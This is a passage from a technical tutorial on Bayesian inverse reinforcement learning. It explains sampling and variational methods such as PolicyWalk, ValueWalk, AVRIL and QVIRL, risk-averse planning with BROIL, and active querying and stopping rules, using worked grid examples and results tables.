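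5. It divides the posterior density of the proposed reward by that of the current one. It accepts the proposal with this probability, or always if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise it stays where it is.
6. It returns to step 2, and the reward functions it visits become the samples.

Suppose the current sample gives the puddle a reward of −5, the sampler proposes −6, and the other squares keep their true rewards. The only data is one trip in which the expert went up from D. The proposal lowers the Q-value of going right from D from 2.79 to 1.89 and leaves the Q-value of going up at 7.29. If we consider only these two actions and set β = 0.5, the probability of going up rises from 0.905 to 0.937, a ratio of 1.04. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, −6 is 0.80 times as probable as −5. The product of the two ratios is 0.83, so the sampler accepts the proposal 83% of the time.

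After many steps, the share of samples in which E has a negative reward estimates the probability that the expert dislikes the puddle. The samples also show how the rewards depend on each other, for example whether a larger penalty at E requires a larger reward at the dock.

Step 4 saves work because a small change in reward often leaves the best policy unchanged. But a small change can also alter the policy completely. If a proposal raises the reward at E from 0 to 1, the robot can drive against the wall there and collect 1 point per step forever, which is worth 10. The best plan from D is then to go to E and stay there.

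Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states. Their proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as states are added. They argue that this is no real restriction because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards, but β multiplies the rewards in the likelihood, so smaller rewards at the same β describe a less reliable expert. With 100 states, rewards between −0.01 and 0.01, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the expert is at most 1.22 times as likely to choose the best action as the worst. The theorem is therefore of little use when the expert usually chooses well.

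The PolicyWalk experiments used random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect experts. One had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The average of PolicyWalk's samples was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and it led to a better policy. Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of the Bayesian model, since it returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

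### What each sample costs

To compute the likelihood of a proposed reward function, the learner needs its Q-values, and finding them means solving the planning problem. PolicyWalk may have to do this thousands of times. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the Q-values require a deep network, solving the planning problem once can take hours.

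A method can reduce this computation in two ways, which can be combined. It can search over Q-values instead of rewards, because computing rewards from Q-values is much easier than the reverse. It can also replace the long sequence of samples with a distribution fitted by gradient descent.

Getting from optimal Q-values to a reward takes one inverse Bellman step:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

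Consider a task with two states, X and Y, in which the expert can stay or switch to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. Someone proposes the four Q-values in this table:

| State and action | Q-value | Value of the next state | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |
| X, switch | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Y, stay | 10 | 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| Y, switch | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |

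We can find with four subtractions that the only reward is 1 point for staying in Y. Computing the values from the rewards takes repeated use of the ordinary Bellman equation. Starting from zero, it takes 44 sweeps to get within 1% of the value of Y.

If the proposed Q-value for switching from X rises from 9 to 9.5, the implied reward for that action becomes 0.5. The two actions that lead to X now each have an implied reward of −0.45, because X has become more valuable and their own Q-values haven't changed. Every set of Q-values implies exactly one reward function, so a sampler can propose any Q-values and evaluate the resulting rewards under the prior.

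### ValueWalk

ValueWalk, the method in *Walking the Values*, samples Q-values. At each step, it proposes a set of Q-values and derives the reward from them. It then evaluates the prior at that reward and the likelihood at those Q-values, and accepts or rejects the Q-values and reward together.

The prior needs a correction, because a small region of Q-values can correspond to a larger or smaller region of rewards:

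$$p(Q)=p(R)\,\det(I-\gamma \bar P).$$

The matrix P̄ gives the probability of each next state-action pair if the expert always continues with the best action. In the two-state example, the determinant is 0.1 if it is best to switch at X and stay at Y, and 0.01 if it is best to stay in both. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference in practice.

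All of these calculations are differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This form of MCMC follows the gradient of the posterior to make proposals that are far away but still probable, and its samples are therefore less alike. Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk the same kind of proposals, which separates the two sources of speed. They measured the seconds needed for one effective sample, meaning as much information as one independent sample would provide:

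| Method | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For 1,000 effective samples on the largest grid, PolicyWalk would need almost three days and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. Gradients speed up sampling by a factor of 13, and sampling Q-values speeds it up by another factor of 24. On the smallest grid, where the posteriors were compared, the two methods gave matching results.

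ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by sampling the weights of a small neural network that computes Q-values. On three standard control tasks, it came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a variational method. But it took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, such as normal ones, and adjusts its parameters until the result is as close as possible to the posterior. For a fitted distribution q over rewards, this amounts to maximising

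$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid R)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big).$$

The first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second keeps q close to the prior. The first term is still difficult to compute because it depends on the optimal Q-values for every reward possible under q.

Chan and van der Schaar avoid this in AVRIL by training two networks together. One outputs a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and the other outputs a single set of Q-values. For each recorded step and the one after it, the objective adds

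$$\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big)+\lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big).$$

The first term is the behavioural cloning likelihood. The last term pushes the reward implied by the Q-values to be probable under q, and λ sets its weight. *X-KD* (2026) points out that the likelihood term doesn't depend on the reward, so only the last term connects the reward to the expert's behaviour. *X-KD* reuses the objective to distil language models, and *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts it to alignment.

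AVRIL made it possible to run a form of Bayesian IRL on medical records. Chan and van der Schaar trained it on daily records of intensive-care patients to predict when doctors would use a ventilator or antibiotics. Of the methods they compared, it predicted held-out decisions most accurately. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient also rose as blood oxygen fell, which makes medical sense. However, nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so they couldn't check whether AVRIL's uncertainty about it was right.

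There is reason to doubt AVRIL's uncertainty estimates. All of its reward estimates have to fit one set of Q-values, although many sets could explain the demonstrations. The last term of its objective also favors a q that is narrow around the reward implied by those Q-values. If that reward equals the prior mean, the variance that maximizes the objective is 1 − λ times the prior variance, where λ is a constant the designer picks, however many demonstrations the learner has.

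Bajgar and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on λ in a nine-state grid. With λ = 0.1, the result was close to the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64, and with λ = 0.5, almost all uncertainty disappeared. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing what to ask the expert.

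### A distribution over the Q-values

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, combines both ways of saving work. Like AVRIL, it fits a distribution, but over Q-values. It then uses the inverse Bellman step to turn this into a distribution over rewards. IQ-Learn also recovers a reward from Q-values, but it uses a single estimate of them instead of a distribution.

A neural network takes a state-action pair and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for its Q-value, along with an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. Pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values. These correlations matter because the expert's choices reveal only differences between Q-values. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an action's Q-value and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 10. The implied reward has a standard deviation of 13.5 if the two values are independent,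 but 1.7 if their correlation is 0.99.

The inverse Bellman step contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several normal variables isn't normal. QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution of about the same mean and variance, using a method Clark published in 1961. If two actions have independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger one averages 0.56. Using the Q-value of the action with the highest mean would give an average of 0, but it is easier to program, and Bajgar and colleagues report that it usually works well too.

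The probability of the expert's action also has to take the uncertainty into account, for which QVIRL uses the approximation

$$p(a\mid s)\approx\left(\sum_{a'}\exp\left(-\frac{\beta\,(\mu_a-\mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1+3\pi^{-2}\beta^2\sigma_{aa'}^2}}\right)\right)^{-1},$$

where μ_a is the mean Q-value of action a and σ²_aa' is the variance of the difference between two Q-values. With two actions, β = 1 and a mean difference of 2, the better action has a probability of 0.88 if the learner is certain of the difference. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the probability is 0.79. An uncertain learner therefore makes less extreme predictions.

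Training minimises the negative log-probability of the expert's actions plus the KL divergence between the implied reward distribution and the prior. In a small task with known dynamics, the KL term covers every state and action, so the learner can infer something about states the expert avoided. In larger tasks, it covers only the steps in the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding other steps, for example from the learner's own practice.

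In these larger tasks, the learner often has only one observed outcome for each action. The reward computed from that outcome is exact if the action always has the same outcome, but noisy otherwise. If the wheels sometimes slip at D, the value of going up is about 7.11 and its true reward is 0. A recorded success gives an estimated reward of 7.11 − 0.9 × 8.1, or −0.18, and a recorded slip gives 0.71. These estimates average out to zero only with enough examples of both.

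### How accurate QVIRL's uncertainty is

Bajgar and colleagues tested the posterior on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. On each grid, the learner knew the dynamics and received five demonstrations of five steps each. The researchers used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference, and chose the λ that made AVRIL match this reference most closely on ten other grids.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
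|---|---|---|---|
| States whose true reward lies in the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density at the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's distribution of rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

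QVIRL's 90% intervals contain 90% of the true rewards, as they should, while AVRIL's miss almost half.

Good coverage alone doesn't show that a method has learned much from the expert. The true rewards came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, which was also the learner's prior. A learner that ignored every demonstration and returned the prior would also have about 90% coverage. Its average log density would be about −2.52, only slightly worse than QVIRL's, because 25 recorded steps provide little information about 64 squares.

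The distance from ValueWalk's rewards is stronger evidence, because ValueWalk, the reference, does use the demonstrations. QVIRL's rewards are much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's are, but its action predictions are only slightly closer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A policy planned for QVIRL's average reward got 71% of the way from random to optimal performance, compared with 75% for ValueWalk, so QVIRL learned something useful. The posterior also supports cautious policies and helps a learner choose its next question.

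In Lunar Lander and a simulated highway, QVIRL reached roughly the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up by 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the highway task. Each of these runs took between 2 and 15 minutes on a single processor core, which makes QVIRL far more practical than ValueWalk for repeated experiments.

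### Atari from raw pixels

QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train on raw pixels. Bajgar and colleagues gave each method 20 demonstrations of Pong and Space Invaders. They measured the game score and the average log-probability that each method assigned to the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations:

| Method | Pong score | Pong log-probability | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-probability |
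|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

Cloning, IQ-Learn and QVIRL score nearly the same on Pong. On Space Invaders, IQ-Learn leads QVIRL by 39 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference. These scores are therefore no reason to prefer QVIRL to IQ-Learn if one only wants a good player.

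QVIRL had a clearer advantage in predicting the expert's held-out actions, doing much better than every other method in both games. Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers calculated the predictions. QVIRL's probabilities average over its uncertainty, while the other methods' probabilities come from a single set of scores, so a confident mistake hurts their results much more.

The results show that QVIRL is much less overconfident than the alternatives, but it still doesn't predict these experts well. Both games normally use six actions, and giving each the same probability would score −1.79, which is better than any method in the table.

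The main tests also favoured QVIRL, because the experts were programs that chose actions according to the Boltzmann-rational model and QVIRL received the correct value of β. In a separate test on grids, where QVIRL received the wrong β, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. Human experts may depart from the model in ways that no single β can describe.

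In continuous tasks and Atari, QVIRL's uncertainty also depends on its own weight, again written λ, that balances the prior against the demonstrations. The fitted distribution is normal, while true posteriors over rewards can be skewed. On a small grid, QVIRL roughly matched the true posteriors' means and variances but missed some of the skew. Two Atari games are too few to show that the method works on pixels in general, particularly since each needed its own hand-designed prior over images.

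### What the posterior adds to maximum-entropy IRL

The main alternative to Bayesian IRL also uses probabilities, but returns one reward function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each path by its feature counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They give the path a reward equal to a weighted sum of these counts. If moves always work as intended, the probability of a path ζ with feature counts f_ζ and weights θ is

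$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}}.$$

The model is the most random distribution over paths whose average feature counts match the expert's. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature whose average count is higher for the expert than under the model, and lowers the weight of any feature whose count is lower, until the counts agree.

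Suppose the six squares allow two paths, which differ only in whether they cross the puddle. With a penalty w for crossing, the probability of crossing is 1/(1 + e^w). If the expert crosses on one trip in ten, the model matches that rate at w = ln 9, or about 2.2. If the expert never crosses in ten trips, no finite w matches the rate of zero. The estimate of w then keeps growing until someone stops the training or adds a penalty on large weights.

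A posterior gives a more sensible answer in the second case. With the same path model and a uniform prior between 0 and 10, the penalty is above 2.5 with a probability of about 95%. The ten trips make a small penalty unlikely, but only the prior limits how large it can be, and a single estimate doesn't show this difference.

Maximum-entropy IRL also differs from Ramachandran and Amir's method in its model of the expert. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one town to another. One splits off immediately, and the other two share their first road. In Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann-rational model, the expert chooses at each junction, so the separate route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

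Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most probable route matched 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for the fastest route. The maximum-entropy model also gave the typical held-out trip about three times the probability that the junction-by-junction model gave it. These results favour modelling whole paths for this kind of driving, but the comparison didn't measure whether a posterior is useful. A Bayesian learner can also use the maximum-entropy model as its likelihood, but the tractable version of that model is only an approximation when moves have random outcomes.

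A single estimate takes much less computation than a posterior. The taxi model had only a few weights to learn from about 1,850 trips, so the plausible estimates may be similar enough to give almost the same route. The posterior is more useful when demonstrations are few or ambiguous. In one of ValueWalk's grids, the expert always headed for a square that ended the episode. The posterior gave that square either a positive reward or a slightly negative one, though a negative reward was possible only if other squares were negative too. The expert might have wanted to reach the square or just to end the episode.

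## Choosing a policy and the next question from the posterior

A Bayesian learner ends up with many possible reward functions, which may call for different policies, but it has to choose one policy to act on. If the expert is available, the learner can also use the posterior to help decide which demonstration to request next.

### Planning for the average reward

The usual choice is the policy with the highest expected return over the posterior. To find it, the learner doesn't have to plan for each reward function separately. The expected return J(π,r) of a policy π under a reward r is the sum of the policy's occupancies times the rewards. When the dynamics are fixed, the occupancy measure ρ_π doesn't depend on the reward, so averaging over the posterior gives

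$$\mathbb E_{r\mid\mathcal D}\big[J(\pi,r)\big]=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\;\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)\mid\mathcal D\big]=J(\pi,\bar r),$$

where r̄ is the posterior mean reward. Since this holds for every policy, the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected return. The learner can average its samples into a single reward function and plan once.

Suppose a wall separates D from A on the six squares, so the robot can reach the dock only through the puddle. Under the posterior, the puddle's penalty is 5 with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1. Crossing is worth 2.79 in the first case and −37.71 in the second, for a posterior average of −1.26. Planning with the mean penalty of 9.5 gives the same value, 0.9 × (−9.5 + 8.1) = −1.26. The robot should therefore stay at D, which is worth 0.

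*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) points out that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning often plans for either the mean or the most probable reward. The two choices can lead to very different behaviour when an unlikely reward function contains a large loss.

The proof requires a policy's occupancy measure to be the same under every hypothesis. If the learner is also unsure about the dynamics, the occupancy measure differs between hypotheses, and planning with the average reward and average dynamics can give a suboptimal policy.

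### Guarding against the worst cases

A policy that maximises expected return can still have large losses in a few cases if gains elsewhere make up for the losses. A designer may not want that in a car or a medical system. One alternative is to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share of cases, such as the worst tenth.

Suppose reward A has probability 0.9 and reward B has probability 0.1. A bold action yields 1 under A and −2 under B, while a cautious action yields 0.5 under both:

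| | Under A | Under B | Mean | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | −2 | 0.7 | −2 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bold action has a higher mean than the cautious one but does worse over the worst tenth of cases. Over the worst fifth, half of which come from A, the bold action averages −0.5. It does better than the cautious action only if the average covers more than the worst 60% of cases.

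A related measure, value at risk, is the return at the edge of the worst share. The bold action yields at least 1 in 90% of cases, so its value at risk at that level is 1, and the −2 has no effect. Brown and colleagues give this insensitivity to rare disasters as one reason to prefer CVaR. Another reason is that finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems.

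Their method, BROIL, lets the designer choose a compromise between the mean and the worst cases:

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[J(\pi,r)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q\big[J(\pi,r)\big],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_q[X]=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\tfrac1q\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\Big).$$

The parameter q is the share of cases counted as worst. Brown and colleagues write α for 1 − q, so their α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5%. With λ = 1 the method plans for the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it plans only for the worst cases. In the example above, with q = 0.1, the method chooses the bold action only if λ is above about 0.93.

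With a finite set of sampled rewards, this becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. The program chooses an occupancy for each state-action pair rather than a policy, because returns are linear in occupancies. Its constraints require each state's total occupancy to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing each action's occupancy by its state's total gives the policy. Brown and colleagues report that solving problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

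The first test of BROIL used a factory machine that passes through four stages of ageing. Replacing parts is expensive, but not replacing them in an old machine carries a small risk of a very high cost. There were no demonstrations, so the test drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and considered the worst 1%, or 20 samples. The policy for the mean reward never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, the policy always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes did so in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ made the worst cases much less costly but slightly reduced expected return.

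In the second test, the learner received one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The expert stayed on white, but the demonstration didn't cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out crossed red. The policy for the mean reward took this shortcut. A policy that maximised its worst-case return also crossed one red square, because some samples penalised white squares nearly as much as red ones, so a long detour was risky too.

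A learner can avoid this by measuring its return relative to the expert's under each reward function. If white squares reduce reward, the expert also lost reward on them, so the comparison mainly penalises entering red squares, which the expert never did. With λ = 0, this version avoided red squares entirely. The designer must therefore choose what counts as a bad outcome as well as how much weight to give it.

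BROIL did better in this test than maximum-entropy IRL and a method that plans for the worst possible reward. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, which gave BROIL an advantage. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and actions by replacing the linear program with gradient-based training.

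### How much caution depends on the posterior

Bajgar and colleagues compared the two kinds of planning on the 100 grids they used to test QVIRL. For each inference method, one policy maximised the mean return and another the average return in the worst tenth of cases. On the scale they used, a random policy scores 0 under the true reward and the best policy scores 100. They calculated the last two columns with ValueWalk's posterior, so those scores can exceed 100:

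| Policy | Return under the true reward | Expected return over the posterior | Return in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, worst tenth | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

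Caution lowered QVIRL's expected return from 106.4 to 89.6. The return in the worst tenth rose by 0.7, but the standard errors of the two scores were 3.9 and 2.8, so there is no clear evidence that caution achieved its purpose. ValueWalk's expected return fell by less and its return in the worst tenth rose by 2.2, which is also small compared with the standard errors.

The likely reason is that QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in its tails than around its mean, as Bajgar and colleagues suggest. A cautious policy depends on the tails, which a normal approximation is likely to get wrong. For AVRIL, caution improved all three scores, probably because its mean reward was a poor guide and a cautious policy relies on it less.

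The last row shows that a good policy can look risky to a learner that knows little about the reward. The best policy for the true reward crosses squares that the demonstrations didn't cover, and many of the sampled rewards assign large losses to some of those squares.

Caution does change QVIRL's behaviour sensibly in a simpler case. Bajgar and colleagues built a small grid with one square of unknown reward on the shortest route to the goal. Planning with the mean reward gave a Q-value of 8.0 for crossing the square and 5.2 for going around. When they subtracted two standard deviations from the square's mean reward, the value of crossing fell to 2.7, and the learner went around.

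### Choosing where to ask

A cautious learner may give up reward because it doesn't know something the expert could easily show it. With the wall in place and the two possible penalties, the robot at D can get an average reward of at most 0 without knowing which penalty applies. If it found out first, it would cross when the penalty was 5 and stay when it was 50, for an average of 0.9 × 2.79, or about 2.51. No demonstration can be worth more than that to the robot, so asking for one makes sense only if the loss from asking is smaller.

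In active IRL, the learner chooses the situation in which the expert demonstrates. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this procedure:

1. The learner draws reward functions and their Q-values from the posterior.
2. For each possible start state, it simulates the demonstrations that a Boltzmann-rational expert would give under each sample.
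3. It estimates how informative a demonstration from that state would be on average.
4. It asks the expert to start from the most informative state.
5. It adds the new demonstration to the data, updates the posterior and repeats.

DAgger also collects new expert actions, but in states that the learner has reached. Here the learner can ask about a dangerous state without entering it, if someone can put the expert there, for example in a simulator.

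One way to score a start state s₀ is the expected information gain about the reward:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0)=\mathbb E_{r\mid\mathcal D}\,\mathbb E_{\tau\mid r,s_0}\big[\log p(\tau\mid r,s_0)-\log p(\tau\mid s_0,\mathcal D)\big],$$

where τ is the demonstration. The gain is large when different rewards predict different behaviour. Randomness in the expert's choices adds nothing by itself, because it lowers both probabilities.

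The same calculation shows why the learner would find out little about the puddle from another trip on the original floor. Without the wall, the expert goes up from D whether the penalty is 5 or 50. If β = 1 and we consider only up and right, the first action provides about 0.0015 of the 0.47 bits needed to settle the question. With the wall, going up leaves the expert in place, and the first action provides about 0.11 bits, because an expert facing a penalty of 50 would almost never go right.

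Information about the reward isn't always useful for acting. If the learner already avoids a lava pit, it may not need to know whether the penalty for entering it is 50 or 90. Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose a second score, PAC-EIG, which measures information about the learner's own mistakes. For each state and each alternative action, the learner's present choice is at least as good as the alternative, slightly worse or clearly worse. PAC-EIG is the expected information gain about which of these three holds in each case. A weighted version gives more importance to states the learner expects to visit often.

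A third approach is to look for large possible losses. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced ActiveVaR, in which the learner asks in the state where a high quantile of its regret is largest. Regret is the best possible return minus the return of the learner's policy. This method selects states from which the learner could lose a lot of return, but the mistake that causes the loss may happen in a later state.

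Suppose a route has two junctions. At the first, one exit earns 2 points and the other loses 2, and both lead to the second. There, one exit earns 10 and the other loses 10. The learner knows the amounts but not which exit is which. With γ = 0.9, its worst possible regret is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first junction and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first junction. If the expert names only the right exit there, the learner's expected regret, averaged over the two starting points, falls from 10.5 to 9.5. An answer at the second junction would reduce it to 1. Querying the first junction is not a problem if the expert demonstrates the whole route from there, because the demonstration shows the right exit at both junctions.

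### How well the query rules work

An earlier rule for choosing whole demonstrations selects states where the expert's next action is hard to predict, but this can fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" square that the agent can't leave. Every action there has the same value, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses at random. A learner using this rule kept requesting demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful. With either information-based score, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 versions of the grid.

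On a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting squares, the expert gave one action per query. The weighted version of PAC-EIG brought the true regret to zero by the 50th query and did much better than the other rules. The unweighted version only matched ActiveVaR and the reward-based score, so the advantage came from ignoring states that the learner would seldom visit. On an 8 × 8 grid where the learner could start anywhere, ActiveVaR performed about as well as both information-based scores, so its weakness at the two junctions didn't seem to matter much in practice.

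These experiments used MCMC, which took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes after each query. Choosing the next state took almost no time in comparison. A faster way to compute the posterior would therefore make active querying practical in larger tasks, as long as its uncertainty estimates are good enough.

QVIRL seems to meet this condition better than AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues tested both on random 8 × 8 grids, with up to 30 queries chosen by reward-based information gain. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one demonstration and chose among 100 candidate states, and the expert provided 10 steps from each chosen state. Both reward-based information gain and ActiveVaR did substantially better than choosing states at random. QVIRL's posterior can therefore be good enough for choosing questions even where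 it isn't for careful worst-case planning.

### When to stop asking

A learner that stops when its policy no longer changes may stop too early. If the expert repeats the same trip along the top row five times, the policy may stay the same while the learner still has no information about the bottom row.

A learner can instead stop when its policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which is the target that Bajgar and colleagues designed PAC-EIG to reach. For a tolerance ε and a risk δ, this means

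$$P\big(\text{regret of the policy}\ge\varepsilon\mid\mathcal D\big)\le\delta.$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the learner would stop once the posterior probability that its policy's expected return is within 0.1 of the best possible reaches at least 90%. In the experiments, the learner always made 150 queries, but with the weighted score its policy met this condition by the 50th query on the 10 × 10 grid.

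Bajgar and colleagues prove that a learner using PAC-EIG will reach any such target after a finite expected number of queries. If no policy meets the target, then in at least one state the learner's action has a probability of δ/|S| or more of being worse than the best by at least (1 − γ)ε. Here |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. During the process, the learner always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so the same action also has a probability of at least 1/|A| of being the best. The expert would behave differently in these two cases, so observing it there must provide some minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, and it can't keep shrinking by that amount forever. The expected number of queries is therefore at most

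$$\frac{4\ln 3\;|A|^3\,(|A|-1)^4\,|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

For the 10 × 10 grid, with five actions, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, this comes to about nine trillion. That is too large to be useful for planning a budget, but the theorem rules out getting stuck in a jail. The theorem also assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and that the prior over rewards is appropriate.

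ε is hard to choose without knowing the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the regret by 10 without changing which policy is best. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) therefore divides the regret by the difference between the best policy's return and a random policy's return. A threshold of 0.1 then means losing at most 10% of that difference, whatever the scale.

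The learner calculates this normalised regret for each sampled reward and stops when a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile, falls below the threshold. A small set of samples can make this percentile look too low, so Trinh and colleagues replace the estimate with an upper 95% confidence bound. With 100 independent samples, for example, the learner would use the second-largest regret instead of the 95th-smallest.

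On 5 × 5 grids with four types of square, the bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and it was at least as high as the true regret in almost every grid. Trinh and colleagues also describe a version that stops when the learner is confident of beating a known safe policy by a chosen margin. This version may be easier to use when an existing controller already works reasonably well.

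### How many demonstrations active querying saves

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) found that their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other imitation and IRL methods to learn a reward that worked equally well when the dynamics changed.

The learner in their work chooses the dynamics instead of the start state, like adding a wall to the six squares. In a robotics laboratory, this could mean changing an object's weight or a surface's friction. Such changes may cost little compared with a skilled operator's time. They can also reveal parts of the reward that no number of demonstrations under the original dynamics would determine.

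The method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the dynamics whose demonstrations would add the most information in directions where the estimate is still uncertain. It isn't Bayesian, because it uses confidence regions around a single estimate, but it chooses questions by reasoning similar to that of Bayesian methods.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial cycling, the loss from using the estimated reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries. This rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's level of randomness is known. If the expert departs from the assumed model, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour is from optimal.

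## When the inferred goal is wrong

A learner can ask well-chosen questions, collect unlimited demonstrations and still infer the wrong reward. Different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour, the expert may not choose actions in the way the learner assumes, and the true reward may not be among the candidates the learner considers. Each problem has its own remedies, but more demonstrations of the same kind rarely help.

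### Different rewards, same behaviour

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described potential-based shaping, a way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s' as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trip, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. If the potential is zero once the episode ends, every route from the same start loses the same amount, Φ of the starting state, so their ranking stays the same.

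The new reward can look different from the original. Suppose the robot on the six squares collects each square's reward when it leaves that square, and each square's potential is its value under the best policy, for example 7.29 at D and 3.1 at E.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| D up to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0 |
| D right to E | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 3.1 − 7.29 = −4.5 |
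| E up to B | −5 | −5 + 0.9 × 9 − 3.1 = 0 |
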